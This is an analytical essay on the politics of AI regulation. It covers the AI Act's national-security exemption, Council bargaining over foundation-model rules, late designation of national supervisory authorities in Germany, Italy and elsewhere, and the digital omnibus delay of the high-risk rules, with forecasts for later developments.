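The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already excluded systems developed or used only for military purposes, so nobody had to fight for that part of the exemption. It did so because the EU treaties leave defence largely to national governments. Governments later added a broader exclusion for national security in the Council, starting with a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency in November 2021. France was the most visible supporter of this exclusion. The European Parliament's 2023 position didn't include it, but the governments prevailed in the final negotiations.

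Digital and economic officials did most of the Council's work on the Act. The Council's published papers generally identify countries but not ministries, so they can show what France wanted but not whether its armed forces ministry, interior ministry or president's office insisted on it. Intelligence and police services gain more from a national security exemption than armies do, since armies were already exempt.

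The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with 46 members. Its AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence. The organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes them from all its work, in almost identical words. Allison's organisational model explains the treaty's clause best, because the drafters copied a limit their institution had always had rather than adding one at a defence ministry's request.

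The exemptions still matter because each one leaves military AI to be regulated elsewhere. A recital in the EU AI Act says that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. States negotiate that law mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the need for consensus has so far prevented any binding rule on autonomous weapons.

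The EU has limited military AI where it does have authority over defence. The 2021 regulation for the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of targets. It exempts defensive early-warning systems and countermeasures. National defence ministries accepted this condition in return for a fund worth about €8 billion. The condition was easier to accept because they can still develop such weapons with their own money.

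Even the national positions of European governments in Geneva are unclear. On October 22, France and Germany joined about 50 states in calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed them a month later among the countries that resisted a binding law and wanted a voluntary agreement. Their defence ministries might have intervened, or the two governments might have offered a weaker text to keep Russia and the United States in the negotiations, as most of the majority eventually did. No published account gives the reason, so a forecaster who recorded this as a defeat for the foreign ministries would be guessing.

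### Do states copy their rivals?

The remaining prediction is that a state refuses limits whenever its rivals do. As a rough check, the first table shows that at least one of the United States' rivals, China or Russia, refused four of the five commitments, while the United States, as China's rival, refused two.

| Decision | Rival that refused | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US**, 2023 declaration | China | Refuse | Led it |
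| **US**, Seoul | China | Refuse | Endorsed |
| **US**, A Coruña | China | Refuse | Refused |
| **US**, binding protocol | Russia | Refuse | Opposed |
| **China**, A Coruña | United States | Refuse | Refused |
| **China**, binding protocol | United States, Russia | Refuse | Reportedly willing |

The rule is right in three of six cases, no better than a coin toss. Knowing who was president would have been enough to classify all five American decisions correctly, since the three endorsements came under Biden and the two refusals under Trump. But that record covers only one change of president, and I would not expect it to stay perfect.

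A more careful unitary-actor model does better because it accounts for how much each promise requires a state to give up and how easily others can verify it. Voluntary principles require little, so a state can sign them even if its rivals don't. A ban on autonomous weapons could require a state to give up a great deal, and cheating would be very hard to detect, since the same drone can fly with a person choosing the targets or with software doing it. In the race game, slow detection made restraint harder to sustain. This explains American resistance to a treaty without appealing to the Pentagon's influence. It doesn't explain why Washington also refused the undemanding A Coruña document, but the Trump administration's dislike of global AI rules does.

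Agency interests are more useful for predicting the wording of limits. The United States has accepted limits that the Pentagon wrote or already followed, and has resisted giving a company or a foreign government the power to enforce them. This suggests that any text from the next two years of UN talks would cover legal reviews, training and testing, and let each state check its own weapons. The CCW has perhaps a one-in-three chance of adopting a voluntary text of this kind by the end of 2028, and about a one-in-twenty chance of adopting a binding protocol. The states that want a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the main military powers, as they did with landmines. Russia and the United States could not veto that treaty, but it would not cover most of the weapons it is meant to control.

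## Did divided ministries weaken or delay the EU's AI rules?

Any one of the 128 countries in the Geneva weapons talks can stop a decision, but it usually takes at least four to block a law in the Council, where ministers from the EU's 27 governments vote. A law passes if at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population support it. Three opponents cannot block it, even if they represent more than 35 percent. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT. Together they had about 47 percent of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth country to be able to block the AI Act.

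### What counts as an agency in Brussels?

The unitary-actor model can treat the whole EU as one actor that wants safe AI and a strong industry, or each national government as one actor that bargains for its own interest. The bureaucratic-politics model focuses on the bodies within the EU and its national governments. The Commission's digital department drafted the AI Act, national digital and economy ministries bargained over it in the Council, and committees wrote Parliament's version.

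A disagreement between ministries can change a country's vote. German coalition partners usually agree to abstain in the Council when their ministries can't settle on a position, a practice diplomats call "the German vote". Since a law needs a set number of votes in favour, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This gives a single ministry in Berlin some power over European law.

Rivalry among committees also delayed Parliament. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but several committees claimed responsibility for it. Parliament's leaders didn't settle the dispute until December, when they put the consumer protection and civil liberties committees jointly in charge. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, six months after the Council.

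The delay caused by rivalry may have made the law stricter. If Parliament had voted seven months earlier, the vote would have come just before ChatGPT's release. The later vote gave it time to add duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that other products are built on. This is speculative, because the committees could have added such duties anyway, and some officials were already discussing general-purpose AI in 2022.

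### Three governments against binding rules

By October 2023, Spain, which was chairing the Council, had made progress on a tiered approach with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They also wanted no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

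Economic and digital ministries promoted the paper. The three countries' economy and industry ministers had met in Rome on October 30 to coordinate their AI policies. In Germany, Digital Minister Volker Wissing and Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, publicly defended the paper. There is no clear public record of a justice, interior or consumer ministry in any of the three countries trying to stop it.

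So the German ministries most involved agreed, even though different parties ran them. Wissing was a Free Democrat and Brantner a Green, and their parties disagreed about much else. The interests of economic ministries explain this position better than divisions between ministries do, since a ministry that gets credit for growth would be expected to prefer a voluntary code.

But Spain is a counterexample. Its economy and digital ministry led the Council's negotiations and promoted the binding tiers that its French and German counterparts opposed. One possible reason is that Spain wanted a deal before its Council presidency ended in December. Another is that it had no well-known foundation model company to protect.

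#### Companies, or fear of falling behind?

Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' reversal to pressure from their domestic AI companies. France had Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The timing fits this explanation, since Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of about $500 million on November 6 and the three countries' officials rejected binding rules in a Council working group within days. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it.

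Lobbying explains Italy's position less well, because Italy had no comparably prominent company. Its government may have joined to gain influence with two larger partners, or because it also worried about European industry falling behind.

At least one head of state shared that worry. Three days after negotiators reached a deal in December, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. His complaint suggests that the French position went beyond a single ministry. An analyst who treats each state as a single actor could say that France and Germany each saw a chance to build a national AI industry and protected it, and that the companies only had to point out the danger.

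Lobbying and national interest are hard to separate, because both would lead governments with promising AI companies to resist. Either explains the paper better than conflict between ministries does. There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the three governments would have accepted Spain's tiers in November if other ministries had had more say.

#### What was in the December deal?

The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and negotiators worked from that text. They reached a provisional deal on December 8, after three days of talks. Parliament had insisted on binding duties, and European elections were due in June 2024, so a long stalemate could have left the EU without an AI law for years.

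The table compares the final law with the three governments' paper. Details of the paper come from Euractiv and Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU.

| What the paper proposed | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | Binding duties, with codes of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Published data sheets on each foundation model | Technical documentation, plus a public summary of the training data |
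| A European body to draw up guidelines | An AI Office in the Commission that can also enforce the rules |
| No sanctions at first | Duties from August 2025, but no fines for breaking them until August 2026 |
| Rules for the uses of AI rather than the models | Extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |

A systemic risk is one that could affect public safety or the economy on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

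A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

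When the negotiators agreed on the threshold, the Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and it covered no European model. This was a good result for the French and German governments, because the strictest duties applied first to American companies. But the same threshold applies to European companies, so a French or German company that wanted to catch up would have to cross it and take on those duties too.

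The deal is fairly good evidence for bargaining among EU institutions. Neither Parliament nor the three national governments would have chosen this text, and an analyst who treated the EU as one actor would have had trouble predicting it. But the division that mattered was between Parliament and those governments, not between ministries.

German ministries did disagree later over whether to approve the final text. Wissing confirmed Germany's support only on January 30, 2024, three days before the EU's ambassadors voted. Even if Germany had abstained and France and Italy had voted against the text, they would have needed a fourth country to block it. All 27 governments voted in favour, so Germany's hesitation changed little.

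### A deadline for 27 governments

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Each government had until August 2, 2025 to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the organisations that test certain systems before sale.

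*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A few days after the deadline, a Commission official said that some countries had sent in names and most appeared to have missed the date, according to Kroet (2025), *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*.

Counting the countries that have complied is harder than it sounds, because the sources count different things.

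| Date | What the source counted | Countries, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2025** | Single contact points made public by the Commission | 7 |
| **March 2026** | The same | 8 |
| **June 17, 2026** | Both kinds of authority named | 9 |
| **June 17, 2026** | One named, or a plan announced | 12 |
| **June 17, 2026** | Neither named | 6 |

The September figure comes from Kroet's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025), the March figure from Marcelin, and the June figures from a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Three of the eight contact points were still provisional in April, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

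Of the nine countries that had named both authorities by June 2026, at least three (Italy, Slovenia and Finland) did so with laws that took effect after the deadline. If the tracker is complete, at most six of the 27 governments met the deadline. Germany's law took effect in July 2026, bringing the number of countries that had named both authorities to at least ten.

Even the count of nine depends on the criteria used. The tracker includes Denmark because a Danish law naming three authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. But a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark hadn't yet named a national supervisor. This discrepancy may arise because the 2025 law doesn't cover the duties that started in August 2026.

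Designating an authority doesn't guarantee good supervision. Hungary's market surveillance authority is a government minister, although the AI Act requires authorities to act independently.

### Two countries where regulators wanted the job

#### Germany

As early as May 2024, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2024), the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, recommended that the government name the federal data protection commissioner and the state authorities as the supervisors of AI. These authorities already supervised any AI system that processed personal data, and they argued that companies should be able to get advice from one place.

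They had competitors for the job. Martini and Botta (2024) considered four existing bodies: the cartel office, the cybersecurity agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. The states' digital ministers said through their conference, the Digitalministerkonferenz, that they preferred a single federal authority for businesses.

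When the deadline for naming AI supervisors passed, Germany had neither an implementing law nor a designated authority. Hamburg's data protection regulator was already training staff to test AI systems, according to its press release *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The digital ministry then produced a draft law that assigned most supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, including high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts. The Act itself assigns those systems to data protection authorities, according to the state regulators' sharply critical press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025). The draft's reasoning was that these authorities focus primarily on protecting fundamental rights, which could hold back innovation. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, found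 it odd to exclude them for protecting those rights, since that is their job.

The state governments instead wanted less of the work. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the cost of German laws, put the annual cost at €33.1 million for the states and €15.9 million for the federal government. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked the federal government to take over more of the supervision. It warned of duplicate structures and of up to 16 authorities assessing the same tax software. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records the request and the warning, along with the Bundesrat's doubt that it was legal to leave out the data protection authorities.

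This matches the usual picture of a turf war only in part. Regulators whose mission fitted the new task fought to get it, which is consistent with Halperin's point that agencies defend their essential work. Governments that would have had to pay for the task tried to give it away, behaving more like a finance ministry.

The law took effect on July 29, 2026, 361 days late. The Bundesnetzagentur became the main supervisor, with separate authorities for finance and media, and the states may hand their own supervision over to it, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

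The dates allow a rough estimate of what the quarrel cost.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Deadline to the ministry's draft of September 11, 2025 | 40 |
| Draft to cabinet approval on February 10, 2026 | 152 |
| Cabinet approval to the Bundestag's vote on June 11 | 121 |
| Bundestag's vote to the law taking effect | 48 |

A dispute over the role would have caused most of its delay in the second stage, when ministries had to agree on the bill. Even if the dispute caused all 152 days, the law would still have been almost seven months late without it. Other causes are also plausible for that stage. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker suggested officials might have been reconsidering whether the draft broke EU law, but called this pure speculation, according to the Science Media Center. The Bundesrat had many objections but let the bill through on July 10 without asking for mediation, according to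 its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

The simpler explanation for the late start is that Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the next government took office in May 2025 with a newly created digital ministry. The ministry had less than three months to write a law and get it through parliament before the deadline.

#### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also asked to oversee the EU's AI Act, in March 2024, but the government chose the National Cybersecurity Agency and the Agency for Digital Italy instead. The law appointing them took effect on October 10, 2025, ten weeks late. The Future of Life Institute calls it the first national law in the EU to implement the Act.

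The losing regulators in Italy and Germany made much the same complaint, and neither government gave way. Italy was faster mainly because its government stayed in office and stuck to its choice. Both of Italy's winning agencies also answer to the prime minister's office, which made the choice close to a leader override. For about half a year, Germany had no government able to settle the matter.

### Two countries that chose early

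Cyprus avoided the problem by giving every role to its Commissioner of Communications, and the European Commission listed Cyprus among the first seven countries with a contact point. Cyprus has only about a million people, so few other bodies could have taken on the roles.

Spain acted even earlier, founding a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, before the Act was law. Yet the tracker still listed Spain as partly finished in June 2026, because the proposal for its notifying authority was in a draft law. The Commission's April list also marked the agency's role as awaiting final adoption.

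Cases from four countries don't support a simple rule that rivalry makes governments late. An early choice led to quick compliance in Cyprus but not in Spain, and a contested role delayed Germany for a long time but Italy only briefly.

#### Does anything predict who was late?

The rule looks weaker when more countries are included. Austria indicated in 2023 that an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually become a market surveillance authority, but by June 2026 it had not appointed any authority. Belgium's coalition agreement also pointed to a likely authority, but Belgium had not appointed one by then either. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate could have been rivals but published joint recommendations, and the government still didn't publish its draft law until April 2026.

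Sharing the work among many bodies also doesn't seem to cause much delay. Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities and was one of the earliest countries to finish. Going by the tracker's descriptions, four of the nine countries that had finished chose a single market surveillance authority, and four of the twelve that had partly finished planned to. A difference at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time.

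Population size is a better predictor. By June 2026, eight of the 15 member states with fewer than 10 million people had named both authorities, compared with only one of the 12 larger states, Italy. A gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in 50, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the 10-million cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. Small countries have fewer agencies to choose from, so the gap could be due to less rivalry among agencies. It could equally reflect faster lawmaking or fewer companies to supervise.

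Federalism may matter too. *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021) cites research on German digital government which found that working out which level of government is responsible can be slow and lead to decisions based on the lowest common denominator. None of the EU's three federal countries, Germany, Austria and Belgium, had finished by June 2026, but neither had 15 of the other 24.

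The Act also required governments to identify the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can demand documents about high-risk systems. By June 2026 all 27 governments had done so, including the six that had named no other authority. Austria listed 19 bodies and Belgium 20. Governments could list every candidate, so no agency had to lose out, which fits the bureaucratic account. But these bodies already existed and needed little new money or legislation, which fits Allison's organisational model at least as well.

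The tracker doesn't record disputes, so nobody can calculate whether countries with disputes were late more often than those without. Almost a year after the deadline, 18 of the 27 countries still hadn't finished, so a forecaster in August 2025 should have started by expecting every country to be late. News of a dispute between regulators would have justified only a small change to that forecast. A recent election, a coalition crisis or the lack of a published bill would have been more informative, because Germany had all three and all were public knowledge.

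The Commission could have taken late governments to court, and according to its website, it may start a formal infringement procedure. Most of these governments evidently didn't act any faster because of that threat.

### Who watches the frontier models?

The national delays matter less for frontier models than for hiring software, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. Its powers to demand access to models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

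In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the Commission's enforcement for its slow pace and limited resources. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office has a smaller expertise-authority gap than the American testing centre because it can both examine a model and fine its developer, but its capacity is limited.

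The Commission, which had sole authority over its half of the job, started on time, while most of the 27 governments sharing the other half didn't. This gives only modest support for assigning safety tasks to a single agency, because the Commission also already existed, wanted the power and didn't need a new national law to use it.

### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start applying on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the digital omnibus postponed them. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated July 8 and was published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley, another law firm.

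Stand-alone high-risk AI systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit checks, policing and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Their deadline was extended by 16 months. The deadline for systems built into products, including medical devices, was extended by a year, because the original Act had already given them until August 2027.

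Parliament and the Council postponed the deadlines before they passed, so the EU hasn't broken its own law. But anyone who forecast in 2024 that the high-risk rules would apply by August 2026 was wrong.

#### Missing standards

Technical standards specify how companies can satisfy a general legal duty, such as making a system accurate. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but the work was running at least a year late. Without the standards, a company could make an honest effort to comply and still not know whether it had.

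The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the delay to missing standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than set dates in 2027 and 2028. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* notes that the Commission could therefore have started the rules early if the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made the latest dates the fixed start dates, so companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready sooner.

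#### Pressure from companies and Washington

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose competitiveness report had been influential in Brussels, also asked the EU to pause rules on AI, citing unknown risks. In November the Commission proposed the delay it had ruled out in the summer. Trump had meanwhile threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

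American pressure, however, does not explain which rules were delayed. The rules for general-purpose models, which most affected OpenAI, Google and Meta, began on schedule in August 2025. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which applied to a much wider group of companies, many of them European. Developers of general-purpose models had a finished code of practice to follow, while the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, so the difference fits the standards explanation well.

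The evidence for European business pressure is stronger. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the final law exempts products under the EU's machinery rules from the direct application of the AI Act, and the Commission may add AI requirements to those rules instead. A missing standard is a reason for a delay but not for a lasting exemption. Machine builders, who have a strong lobby in Germany and Italy, had long complained about having to follow two sets of rules.

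#### Divisions inside governments

Many governments were late in naming national authorities, which gave the Commission another argument for delaying the high-risk rules, because much of the EU would have had nobody to enforce them in August 2026. When ministers approved the omnibus in June, two-thirds of their governments hadn't finished naming authorities, so the delay spared those governments some embarrassment. To the extent that rivalry between ministries made governments late, it contributed indirectly to the delay of the rules.

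But the omnibus shows few signs of deadlock. France and Germany publicly supported a one-year delay the day before the Commission proposed its own. The EU took less than eight months to pass the amendment, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Parliament, the Council and the Commission largely agreed on delaying the rules, and the approaching deadline gave them a reason to hurry.

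Missing standards best explain why the EU postponed the rules at all, and business pressure best explains the machinery exemption and the loss of the early-start option. The delay would probably have happened even if every government had named its authorities on time (perhaps a 90% chance), but it would have been less likely than not if the standards had been finished in April 2025.

Before December 2027, the EU will again face the choice of applying the rules or postponing them. For a forecaster, the progress of the standards bodies matters most, followed by the number of countries with working authorities. If the standards are still unfinished in mid-2027, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that the EU will postpone the rules again, regardless of how well national ministries cooperate.
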